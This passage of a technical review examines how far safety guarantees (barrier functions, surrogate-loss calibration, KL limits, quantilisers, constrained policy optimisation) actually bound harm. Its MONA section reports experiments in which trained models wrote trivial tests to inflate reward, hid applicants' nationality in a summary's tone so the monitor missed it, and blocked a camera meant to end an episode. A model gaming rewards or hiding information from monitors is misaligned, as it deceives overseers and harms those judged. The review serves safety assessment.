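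The 2026 theorem instead addresses how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. It improves on a single-action guarantee by measuring danger over a guarded deployment. But it measures danger according to the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues concede that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. The theorems also exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, so an operator worried about small errors adding up over a million actions would need a separate guarantee.

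### Barrier functions for noisy systems

Robots and vehicles move continuously, and noise can disturb them at any moment. Engineers often prove safety for such systems with a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state. It is never negative, is low where the system starts, and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the average rate of change of B is at most c everywhere in the safe region, then

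P(failure within time T) ≤ B(x₀) + cT

where x₀ is the starting state. The right-hand side limits the average value of B at time T or at the first failure, whichever comes first. Every failed run contributes at least 1 to that average, so the share of failed runs cannot exceed it. Here cT plays the same role as nε in the union bound.

When c is zero, the bound becomes B(x₀) for all time. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, point out that this bound is often unavailable. If the noise never vanishes on a bounded region, it will eventually push the system out, so no B with c = 0 exists there.

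They test their method on a system whose state x drifts back towards 0 at a rate equal to its distance from 0, while noise of strength σ disturbs it. The system fails if x reaches 1 or −1. A simple barrier is B = x², whose average rate of change is σ² − 2x². This is at most σ², so c = σ². With σ = 0.1 and a start at 0, the bound on the probability of failure is 1% after one second and 10% after ten. It reaches 100% at 100 seconds and guarantees nothing from then on.

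The bound is vacuous because the barrier is a poor choice, not because the system is dangerous. The system's typical distance from 0 is about 0.07, and failure would need a deviation 14 times as large. With B = x⁴, c falls to 0.000225, so the bound after 100 seconds is 2.25% and becomes vacuous only after 4,400 seconds. An assessor who receives a vacuous bound can reasonably ask the supplier to try a better barrier.

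Santoyo and colleagues also use the tendency of the system to drift back. If the average rate of change is at most −aB + b, with a at least as large as b and both positive, then

P(failure within time T) ≤ 1 − (1 − B(x₀))e⁻ᵇᵀ

For B = x² in the example, this gives a bound of 63% after 100 seconds and 99.995% after 1,000 seconds, which is almost as useless as a bound of 100%. With barriers of degree 16, their bounds over one second were tighter than those of an earlier method, whose bounds became vacuous at high noise levels.

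### A theorem that claimed too much

In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Clark (2020) claimed a much stronger result. The theorem used a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. It stated that if the controller always keeps the average rate of change of h at or above −h, the system stays safe for all time with probability one.

Three years later, Clark and Fan (2023) disproved the theorem with a simple counterexample in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*. A particle moves along a line under pure noise, with no drift and no control, and is safe while its position x is at least 0. Let h = x. The average rate of change of h is 0, which is never below −h in the safe region, so the condition holds. But the noise can still push the particle below zero. If the particle starts at 1 and the noise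 has unit strength, it has a 32% chance of crossing zero within one unit of time and a 92% chance within 100, and it is certain to cross eventually.

The mistake was in an induction. Clark's proof divided time into intervals that ended whenever h crossed a chosen level, and showed that the required property carried over from each interval to the next. It tacitly assumed that these intervals would eventually cover all of time. Pure noise crosses a level infinitely often in an instant, so all the crossing times after the start coincide, and the induction never gets past that moment. Similarly, someone who walks half a mile, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, never gets beyond one mile.

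So and colleagues list five later works that relied on the false guarantee. They repair it by adding a term to the condition:

(average rate of change of h) − s²/h ≥ −h² k(h)

Here s is the strength of the noise in h, and k is a function that is zero at the edge and rises with h. Near the edge, the controller must push the system back with a force that grows like 1/h. With unit noise, the force must be about 1,000 at a distance of 0.001. A force that grows without limit but more slowly, such as 1/√h, still leaves some chance of failure.

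Real motors have limited force, so if the noise persists at the edge of the safe region, a supplier who claims safety for all time with probability one should have to explain where the extra force comes from. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, illustrate this with a system that needs only bounded force to stay safe without noise but unbounded force with it.

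They also give a bound for the kind of condition Clark used. If the average rate of change of h is at least −kh, where k is now a constant, and h never exceeds h_max, the chance of staying safe until time T is at least

(h(x₀) / h_max) e⁻ᵏᵀ

(The printed exponent has h_max in place of k, which cannot be right in general because multiplying h by ten would change the bound without changing the system.) Clark's condition has k = 1, so the guaranteed chance of safety is at most 37% after one unit of time and 0.005% after ten.

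### Planning a few steps ahead

Even a perfect prediction of the next few steps can miss a failure that is already unavoidable. A car may be moving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian, but a check that looks only one step ahead will pass it if the collision is further away than that. Engineers have three main ways to make a short-horizon check cover later steps too.

Model predictive control plans H steps, carries out the first, and then plans again. Requiring every plan to end in a safe set, a set of states where a known backup controller can keep the system indefinitely, extends the guarantee beyond those H steps. For a car on an empty side road, the set could be "stationary at the kerb". Once the system has one such plan and takes its first step, the remaining steps followed by one step of the backup controller form another valid plan of length H. The system therefore always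 has a safe option, even if the planner finds nothing better. The backup policies of Yun and colleagues use the same idea. The argument requires an accurate model or enough margin to absorb the worst disturbance. The safe set must also suit the setting, because a stationary car is not safe everywhere.

Bounded model checking searches for any sequence of up to H steps that leads to failure. If it finds none, the system could still fail at step H + 1, unless H is large enough that longer sequences reach no new states. In a system with N states, the shortest route to a failure never visits a state twice, so it has at most N − 1 steps. A complete search to that depth that finds no failure therefore rules out failure at any depth. The required depth can be very large. For example, a program that fails when a 32-bit counter overflows runs correctly for more than four billion steps, so a search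 of the first thousand would find nothing wrong. An assessor should ask for a proof that the search went deep enough. The method also determines only whether a failure is possible, not how likely it is.

The third repair assumes that once a violation is unavoidable, it happens soon. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every sequence of actions leads to one. They assume that a violation follows any irrecoverable state within H steps, whatever the agent does. For the car, H is the number of steps it takes to stop.

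This makes it possible to calculate a penalty large enough to deter every unsafe action. After a violation, the agent receives −C at every step forever. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the best policy is safe whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 for H = 10, about 100 for H = 459, and about 23,000 for H = 1,000. The required penalty grows with H at the rate needed to cancel the discount on a late violation.

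If the assumption is wrong, the calculated penalty may be too small. Suppose sealing a plant's coolant valve raises the reward from 0.5 to 1 per step but destroys the plant 459 steps later, and nobody can reopen the valve. With the penalty for H = 10, sealing the valve has a discounted value of about 99, compared with 50 for leaving it open, so the best policy would seal it.

Thomas and colleagues prove their result for systems without randomness, so it does not cover the agent that always proceeds. They extend it to uncertain models by planning for the worst next state the model allows. This was too conservative in practice, so they averaged over several learned models instead. They looked ten steps ahead in every experiment, and looking further would have given the learned models' errors more time to accumulate. On four simulated robots, the method achieved competitive rewards with fewer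 violations than standard safe-learning methods, but it did not eliminate violations.

### When a short horizon is the safety measure

A short horizon can also be deliberate. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training agents to be short-sighted so that they have no incentive to carry out harmful long-term plans. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses early steps to set up a high reward that its designers would not have wanted to give. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because the later reward also reinforces the earlier steps.

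MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training maximises

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only through steps whose value the overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this objective, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of the present step.

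In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high but its code was bad. With MONA its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. In another experiment, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application before deciding on it. With ordinary training it learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not notice. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality and scored about as well as possible without it.

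A third experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent on a grid earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera was supposed to end the episode after the first block. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera and push in a second block. But when the overseer's foresight was poor, agents with very short horizons failed to do the task. Intermediate horizons are possible, and unlike a discount, they give no weight to rewards beyond the cut-off. Farquhar and colleagues warn, though, that once the horizon exceeds one step, those rewards can still affect training indirectly.

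The method does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers. It may prevent the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer cannot understand. The protection disappears if approval depends on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model, the agent learned to smuggle the nationality to that copy instead. In early 2025, they thought the method was probably unnecessary for existing systems and proposed it mainly for future systems whose plans people could not evaluate.

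MONA's horizon determines which later rewards can influence training, whereas a guarantee's horizon determines which failures someone has checked for. Shortening MONA's horizon removes a motive for causing late failures but does nothing about accidents. The running agent would fail just as often after myopic training, unless the overseer knew about the risk and disapproved of proceeding. The theorem about incentives also gives no probability of harm, so an assessor cannot use it in place of a limit on that probability over the whole deployment.

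## Surrogate losses and learned measures of harm

Even a limit on the probability of harm over a whole deployment needs a definition of harm that a computer can evaluate. For chatbots and other open-ended systems, this definition is usually a learned score. Developers train the score, and then the policy, by minimising quantities that are easier to handle than harm. An assessor has to ask whether low values of these quantities imply little harm, and whether they still do once a policy has learned to score well on them.

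### When a low surrogate loss means few errors

Suppose a filter gives each response a score and rejects it as harmful if the score is above 0. Let y be 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, and let the margin *m* be y times the score, so the filter is right when *m* is positive. The error rate depends only on the sign of the margin, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient-based training cannot use it. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) adds that minimising the number of errors on a sample is computationally intractable for many kinds of classifier. Learning algorithms therefore minimise the average of a surrogate loss φ(m), which falls gradually as the margin rises. A common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

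Suppose a response is harmful with probability η, because similar responses do harm in some contexts and not in others. With a score of α, its expected loss is

η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α)

Bartlett and colleagues call a loss *classification-calibrated* if, for every η other than 1/2, scores that are zero or have the wrong sign cannot bring this expected loss arbitrarily close to its lowest value. (Forecasters use "calibrated" to mean something else, that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.) Bartlett and colleagues prove that a loss is classification-calibrated if and only if, for every distribution of data, driving the average loss to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. A convex loss is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at *m* = 0 with a negative slope there.

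The logistic loss passes this test, but some reasonable-looking losses fail. One of their examples equals e⁻²ᵐ for negative margins and e⁻ᵐ for positive ones. It is convex and always decreasing, but its kink at zero makes the best score exactly 0 for every response whose probability of harm lies between one third and two thirds. The filter therefore gives the same score to a response with a 40% chance of harm and one with a 60% chance.

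Calibration alone does not show how close to the minimum training has to get. For that, Bartlett and colleagues derive a function ψ for each loss such that

ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess loss

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest achievable value. The results differ greatly between losses.

| Loss | Formula | Excess error allowed by an excess loss of 0.01 | Excess loss needed to guarantee an excess error of 1 in 10,000 |
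|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(1 − m, 0) | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(1 − m, 0)² | 10% | 0.00000001 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | 14% | 0.000000005 |
| Exponential | e⁻ᵐ | 14% | 0.000000005 |

No supplier is likely to show that training came within five billionths of the lowest possible logistic loss. The bound cannot be improved without assumptions about the data, because for every level of excess error, some distribution comes arbitrarily close to the bound. It can be tighter if few cases are ambiguous. For example, if every response is at least 90% likely to be harmful or at least 90% likely to be harmless, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives a bound that limits the excess error to 2.7 times the excess logistic loss. An excess loss of about 0.00004 would then be enough to keep the excess error within 1 in 10,000.

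These theorems ignore sampling error and assume that the filter can be any function. A real network has a limited size and is trained on a limited sample, and both limits add errors. The error rate also counts a missed harm and a false alarm equally. If every response in some category has a 10% chance of being harmful, the filter with the fewest errors passes them all. An operator who considers missed harms worse needs a loss that weights them more heavily, or a lower threshold for rejection.

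Adding two calibrated losses can also produce a loss that isn't calibrated. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) describes how the cost model in Safe RLHF minimises the sum of two logistic losses, one on "safe" and "unsafe" labels and the other on comparisons between pairs of responses. Suppose annotators call one response unsafe 60% of the time and another 55% of the time, and always judge the first to be worse. The combined loss is lowest when the costs are about 1.17 and −0.46. The second response's negative cost means it counts as safe, although most annotators called it unsafe.

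### Inputs that an attacker can change

For a filter under attack, the relevant error rate counts a case as wrong if the attacker can make the filter mislabel it by changing the input by at most a set distance. The matching surrogate is the highest loss over all inputs within that distance. Adversarial training minimises this surrogate, usually with a convex φ.

Suppose two wordings of a request are each as likely to be harmful as harmless, and an attacker can swap one for the other. A filter that gives both the same label is wrong half the time, whatever the attacker does. A filter that scores one wording +0.001 and the other −0.001 is wrong every time, because the attacker can always pick the wording with the wrong label. Yet its logistic loss under attack is 0.6936, close to the minimum possible 0.6931. Moving the scores closer to zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to that minimum,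 while the error rate stays at 100%. (This simplifies a counterexample that Frank describes.) *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) explains that when the evidence is evenly balanced, convex losses favour scores near the boundary, where a small change to the input can flip the label.

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, prove that a continuous loss can be calibrated under attack only if it is calibrated in the ordinary sense and α = 0 does not minimise

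½ φ(α) + ½ φ(−α)

For a convex loss, this average is never below φ(0), so α = 0 always minimises it. No convex loss therefore qualifies, however small the attacker's changes. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) proves a similar result for particular families of classifiers, including neural networks, and warns that the usual form of adversarial training may have serious flaws.

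Frank gives the exact condition under which minimising a loss under attack also minimises the error rate under attack, for every distribution. For a loss that is continuous, never rises with the margin and approaches 0 as the margin grows, this holds if and only if the lowest value of the average above is strictly less than φ(0). One loss that meets this condition stays at 1 for negative margins, falls in a straight line to 0 as the margin rises to some ρ, and stays there. With this loss, a classifier's excess error under attack is at most twice its excess loss. But the loss isn't convex, so training may settle on a poor solution, and the bound helps only if training brings the loss close to its minimum.

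Convex losses can still work despite the negative results. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that under reasonable assumptions about the data, including that it has a probability density, a convex loss works if and only if the best classifier under attack is unique in a certain sense. Different classifiers can be best, as long as every classifier "between" them is also best. The example with two wordings fails this test because labelling both harmful is as good as labelling both harmless, but labelling one of each is worse. Frank considers such cases atypical.

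An assessor also needs to check the definitions. Meunier and colleagues report that papers at leading conferences contradict one another, partly because they count a score of exactly zero differently. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) notes that what it calls consistency is often called calibration elsewhere.

### Why a small average error says little about rare harms

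Suppose a learned cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a mean squared error of 0.0001 on its training distribution. A case where it is off by more than 0.5 has a squared error above 0.25, so such cases make up at most 0.0001/0.25, or 0.04%, of that distribution. If a policy visits them a thousand times more often than they occur in training, the learned cost can be off by more than 0.5 in 40% of the cases the policy visits.

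A low mean squared error is weak evidence that a model has learned to measure harm, even before any optimisation. If one training case in 10,000 is harmful and labelled 1, and the rest are labelled 0, a model that has learned nothing about harm and returns 0 for every case has a mean squared error of exactly 0.0001.

Optimising a policy against a learned score tends to produce outputs whose scores are too favourable, because it selects for favourable scores, including mistaken ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough. The learned score must also be reliable on the outputs that optimisation makes more likely.

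Training is not the only kind of optimisation. Many systems sample N responses, discard those that a safety model rejects, and return the remaining one with the highest learned reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove that this can make harm almost certain even if both learned models have tiny average errors. In their worst case, a small share of responses is harmful, passes the filter and always outranks the safe ones. The procedure then returns a harmful response whenever the sample contains one. If the share is 0.04%, which a mean squared error of 0.0001 allows when the filter's threshold is 0.5, the probability is

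1 − 0.9996ᴺ

This is 10% for 256 samples, 33% for 1,000 and 98% for 10,000. It cannot be higher, because the procedure can return a harmful response only if it has sampled one. An operator who uses 256 samples and wants at most a 1% chance of harm per prompt therefore needs the share of harmful responses that pass the filter to be below about 0.004%.

Whether the worst case happens depends on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for each of 714 adversarial prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and used a separate classifier to judge harm. With one reward model, the harmful share of returned responses rose from 9.1% with a single sample to 13.4% with 256. With another, on the same responses and filter decisions, it fell to 6.8%. Because the classifier is a learned model, the comparison is more reliable than the absolute rates.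 The comparison suggests that a supplier who changes only the reward model should repeat the safety test.

### When accuracy does limit harm

An average error can support a bound if something also limits how far optimisation concentrates on the errors. Wachi and colleagues measure this concentration with a coverage coefficient C. For each response the final policy gives, it takes the policy's probability of giving that response divided by the probability under the original model after filtering. C is the average of this ratio over the final policy's own responses. It is 1 if the final policy simply samples from the filtered model. If a share κ of the filtered model's responses is harmful, then

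P(harmful response) ≤ κ + √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ))

They also show that κ is at most the safety model's mean squared error divided by b²q, where b is the filter's threshold and q is the share of responses that pass. If the error is 0.0001, the threshold is 0.5 and almost all responses pass, κ is at most about 0.04%.

| C | Limit on the probability of a harmful response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% |
| 1.23 | 1% |
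| 2 | 2% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 400 | 40% |
| 2,500 | vacuous |

The row for 400 closely matches the policy that visits the bad cases a thousand times too often, which shows that the bound can be tight. Optimisation that keeps C near 1 barely changes the system, so a low bound has to come mostly from the accuracy of the safety model.

To limit C directly, Wachi and colleagues propose a gentler reweighting of the filtered responses instead of returning the one with the highest reward. C is then at most 1 plus the range of the clipped reward divided by a penalty weight. With a range of 4 and a weight of 1, C is at most 5 and the limit is about 4%, however many responses the system samples. The method does not remove harmful responses that the filter has already passed, and with the second reward model it returned harmful responses more often than plain selection did (8.7% of the time,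 compared with 6.8%). The sampling results also assume independent samples, so they do not cover agents that use the scores to steer their next attempt.

Other recent theorems also multiply an error by a measure of coverage. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), the regret after training on a corrected reward depends on how accurate the correction is on the outputs people labelled, and on how well those outputs cover the path from the learned reward's best policy to the true reward's best policy. The coverage factor can be arbitrarily large. In practice, this means choosing which outputs to label with this path in mind. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) shows that if the best policy relies on features that the pool of unlabelled data does not cover, no choice of which items to label will reveal the value of those features.

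*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) instead assumes a known ceiling on the proxy's error at each distance from the original policy. Limiting the distance then limits the error that optimisation can exploit. Establishing the ceiling for a real evaluator is an empirical problem separate from the theorem, and an assessor should treat the ceiling as the main claim needing evidence.

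A high win rate cannot replace these measurements. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the best of *n* responses beats a random one with probability n/(n + 1) according to the learned reward, while the loss in true reward can grow in proportion to the reward model's error times √n. At *n* = 99, the win rate is 99% regardless of how good the responses are.

### Predicting the cost of a policy nobody has run

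Reinforcement learning uses a different kind of surrogate when updating a policy. The new policy should stay within a cost limit *d*, but the developer only has runs from the old one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) estimates the new policy's cost by assuming that it will visit the same states as the old one and differ only in the actions it chooses there. The paper's method, CPO, was the first general-purpose one with a guarantee that every policy during training would nearly satisfy a limit on expected discounted cost.

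The assumption about states is accurate for small changes, so CPO limits the average KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, to a step size δ. If the new policy satisfies the estimated constraint exactly, its true cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ a / (1 − γ)²

Here *a* is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from using the new policy to choose one action and then following the old policy.

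With γ = 0.99 and a typical step size of δ = 0.01, the possible excess is about 1,400 times *a*. If each step has a cost of at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. The bound therefore rules nothing out unless *a* is below about 0.07, and *a* can be far larger in a dangerous state. Keeping the excess to 1 when *a* is 1 would require a step size of about 5 billionths.

The example agent is a very favorable case for the bound, because one action adds only 1 in 10,000 to the risk. Suppose a new policy raises the share of the time the agent proceeds from 50% to 57%, about as large a change as δ = 0.01 allows. The true discounted cost rises by 0.0007, but the bound allows it to rise by 0.0098, nearly the whole cost of always proceeding.

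Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that would satisfy the constraint exactly, but expect its steps to be too small to be practical, so they use the fixed limit on divergence instead. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) makes the same substitution for the same reason. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still has the factor of (1 − γ)² in the denominator, and acknowledges that its bounds, like CPO's, omit the error in estimating costs from sampled runs.

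The algorithm used in practice departs further from the theorem. It replaces the cost constraint with a linear approximation and the divergence with a quadratic one, estimates both from sampled runs, and solves the resulting equations only approximately. A line search then shrinks the step until the *estimated* constraint holds. If no step within the limit satisfies the approximate constraint, the algorithm takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing cost. As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues usually add to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

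CPO worked much better than its bound suggests. On simulated robots, including a simple humanoid, it kept the average cost close to the limit through most of training, and the added margin made up for nearly all the approximation error. These results are good evidence that the local approximation is useful for training, but they cover only average cost on those tasks. An assessor should not cite the theorem as the reason to expect the same elsewhere.

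### Putting the estimator's bias into the bound

Mestres and colleagues include the estimation error in their theorem. An estimator is biased if it is wrong on average, so that collecting more runs does not correct it. Suppose the initial policy is safe, the estimate of the constraint has a bias of at most *b*, and each component of its estimated gradient has a bias of at most *g*. With high probability, the violation then stays below

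b + s + (√p g + s)² / (2α(β − Lh))

throughout training. Here *s* is the sampling error, which shrinks with more runs, and *p* is the number of parameters in the policy. The settings α and β belong to the algorithm, *h* is its largest step, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. The theorem also requires bounded estimates, small enough steps and a solvable subproblem at every update. The chance of a bad estimate adds up over the updates, as in the union bound.

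Without discounting, a bias of 0.05 in the cost estimate raises a 1% limit on the chance of a violation to 6%. Discounting makes this worse, because converting back to a real probability divides the bias by γᵀ. At γ = 0.99 over the humanoid's 500 steps, a bias of 0.001 adds about 15 percentage points.

Gradient bias grows with the size of the network. For a small policy with 100,000 parameters, a bias of 0.001 in each component adds about 0.1 to the bound if the denominator is 1. Sampling error is also hard to reduce. If each gradient component lies between −1 and 1, guaranteeing *s* = 0.1 with 95% confidence over 1,000 updates would take about 460 million runs per update.

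Mestres and colleagues point out that tightening the constraint by the full amount of the bound would restore the original limit. But they have no tight figures for the bias of their own estimators, which use learned predictions of future cost, and their experiments did not meet the theorem's requirements on the number of runs or the step size. The result still improves on a theorem that assumes perfect estimates, because an assessor can see from it which numbers are missing.

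### Measuring the error under the final policy

The strongest thing a supplier can offer is a worst-case error. If the learned cost never understates the true cost by more than *e*, on any output the system can produce, then for every policy

average true cost ≤ average learned cost + e

This simplification is sound and holds under any amount of optimisation. Only underestimates of harm matter, so the supplier can ignore cases where the model overestimates it. Nobody can currently prove a useful value of *e* for open-ended text, but doing so may be feasible for a controller with a few measured inputs.

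Failing that, the assessor should ask for the error on independently labelled outputs from the optimised policy. These outputs must come from the whole system after its last round of training, including any filter and any selection among several responses. An error rate on the training distribution can replace this measurement only if it comes with a justified limit on C. For a language model, C is hard to estimate because a few outputs can dominate it.

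The assessor should also ask for the rate of missed harms separately from the overall error, since the model that returns 0 for everything scores very well on overall error. If developers use the test results to adjust the system, the next test needs a fresh sample, because the system has now been partly optimised against the old one.

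## Limiting how far a system departs from a trusted policy

A developer who cannot bound the error of a learned score can instead keep the system close to a reference policy that people trust, such as a human expert or an earlier model with a good record. The developer wants the system to do nothing the reference would not do. In theorems, this goal becomes a limit on KL divergence from the reference, or a rule that the system picks at random among the reference's better options.

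### What a KL budget allows

Let P(x) be the probability that the system produces a run x, and Q(x) the probability that the reference does. The KL divergence, in nats, is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence between the system's policy and the trusted reference policy is zero if the two behave identically and infinite if the system ever does something that the reference never does. A finite limit on the divergence therefore excludes anything with a reference probability of exactly zero. This rarely helps with language models, which give almost every string some probability.

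For other events, an assessor can calculate what the limit permits. Raising an event's probability from ε to p costs at least

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

and a system that changes nothing else pays exactly this.

| Probability under the system | Cost if the reference probability is 1 in a million | Cost if it is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.15 nats |
| 10% | 1.1 nats | 1.7 nats |
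| 50% | 6.2 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 100% | 13.8 nats | 20.7 nats |

A budget of 20 nats of divergence from the reference policy lets a system make a one-in-a-million catastrophe certain, or raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion catastrophe to 97%. The budget looks strict when stated as 0.002 nats per step over 10,000 steps, but divergence adds up over a run, and the system can copy the reference on almost every step and use the whole budget on the few that matter. An assessor should therefore ask for the total over the deployment.

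Developers often use a penalty instead of a fixed budget. Training then maximises

E[r(x)] − β KL(P‖Q)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

P(x) = Q(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, no output can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference. With β at a tenth of R, that factor is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million harm stays below 2.3%. With β at a twentieth of R, the factor is 485 million and the bound is vacuous for that harm. The bound also assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and it fails if the reward has no upper limit.

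*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training in which an automatic checker supplies the reward, points out a more basic weakness: a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves a precise version of this for a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. For each prompt, the best policy under the penalty has the same proportion of wrong answers among its accepted answers as the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Suppose the checker accepts 20% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt and a tenth of those are wrong, so that wrong accepted answers make up 2% of its output. As β shrinks, the checker accepts nearly everything the trained policy produces, and the share of wrong accepted answers in its output rises toward 10%.

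### Choosing among the reference's better options

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit called quantilisation. A quantiliser ranks the reference's options by estimated value and samples from the top fraction q, in proportion to their reference probabilities. With q = 0.1 it picks at random from the best tenth. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property that makes this useful:

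P(x) ≤ Q(x) / q

A quantiliser makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, so for any cost that is never negative, its expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that this limit is 10 times the reference's expected cost when q = 0.1 and 100 times when q = 0.01. The limit holds even if nobody can write the cost down. Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same limit on costs achieves a higher estimated value.

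A quantiliser's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ln(1/q), which is 2.3 nats for q = 0.1, but other policies within that KL limit can be far more dangerous. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, the quantiliser keeps it at or below 1 in 100,000, while a KL limit of 2.3 nats allows it to reach 20%. The quantiliser limits the largest ratio between an output's new probability and its reference probability. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it can stay small even when one rare event becomes far more likely, as long as the probabilities of most other outputs hardly change.

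The requirement that costs are never negative matters here for the same reason as in limits on expected cost. Suppose 1% of the reference's options carry a hidden loss of 1,000 and the rest carry a hidden gain of 10.1, so the average is almost zero. If the harmful options rank highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 chooses one of them 10% of the time and loses about 91 on average. Carey's version of the guarantee accounts for this if the hidden gain has a known upper limit. If it has none, Carey proves that only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

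Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated games with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, when the real aim was to travel forward without falling. The quantilisers beat agents trained to maximise the flawed score in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. Because the networks only approximated true quantilisers, these results are better evidence about the practical method than about the theorem.

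### Single steps and whole runs

A quantiliser can choose a new action at every step, or choose once among plans for the whole run. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten particular actions in a row, and the reference policy takes each with probability 0.1, so it causes the catastrophe with probability 1 in 10 billion. If the dangerous action ranks highest at each step, a quantiliser that applies q = 0.1 at every step is certain to cause the catastrophe. Applying q = 0.1 once to plans for the whole run keeps the probability to at most 1 in a billion.

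The step-by-step factor can grow as fast as (1/q)ⁿ over n steps. Keeping the total factor to 10 over 10,000 steps would require a q of about 0.9998, so the system could discard only the worst 0.02% of options at each step. According to MIRI's account, ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

The damage is smaller if a single action can cause the failure. If the agent fails once in 10,000 attempts and the reference proceeds on one step in 1,000, then over 10,000 steps the reference makes about 10 attempts and has a 0.1% chance of failing. A step-by-step quantiliser with q = 0.1 that prefers proceeding makes about 100 attempts and has a 1% chance of failing. A quantiliser that picks from the tenth of plans with the most attempts makes about 16, and its chance of failing is near 0.16%. An assessor should therefore ask whether the quantiliser ranks single steps or whole plans,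 and how many coordinated steps the failure needs.

### Rewards with extreme errors

KL limits are supposed to stop a policy from exploiting mistakes in a learned reward. Their success depends on how often extreme mistakes occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, and light-tailed otherwise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward of the reference policy's outputs is heavy-tailed, policies can have an average reward as high as you like while their KL divergence from the reference is as close to zero as you like. If the true value of the outputs is light-tailed, so that errors cause the heavy tail, such policies are no better than the reference in the limit.

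Suppose a reference policy's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, so one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference, raises average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence from the reference of 0.15 nats. Producing outputs that score above a million once in every 100,000 outputs raises average reward by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, raising average reward by 10 this way would require a divergence of about 10 nats, whatever the score threshold.

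The theorem applies to harm as well as reward. If the reference policy causes many small accidents and, very rarely, enormous ones, the amount of harm may be heavy-tailed. If it is, no KL limit above zero bounds the expected harm, but a quantiliser still keeps it to at most 1/q times the reference policy's expected harm.

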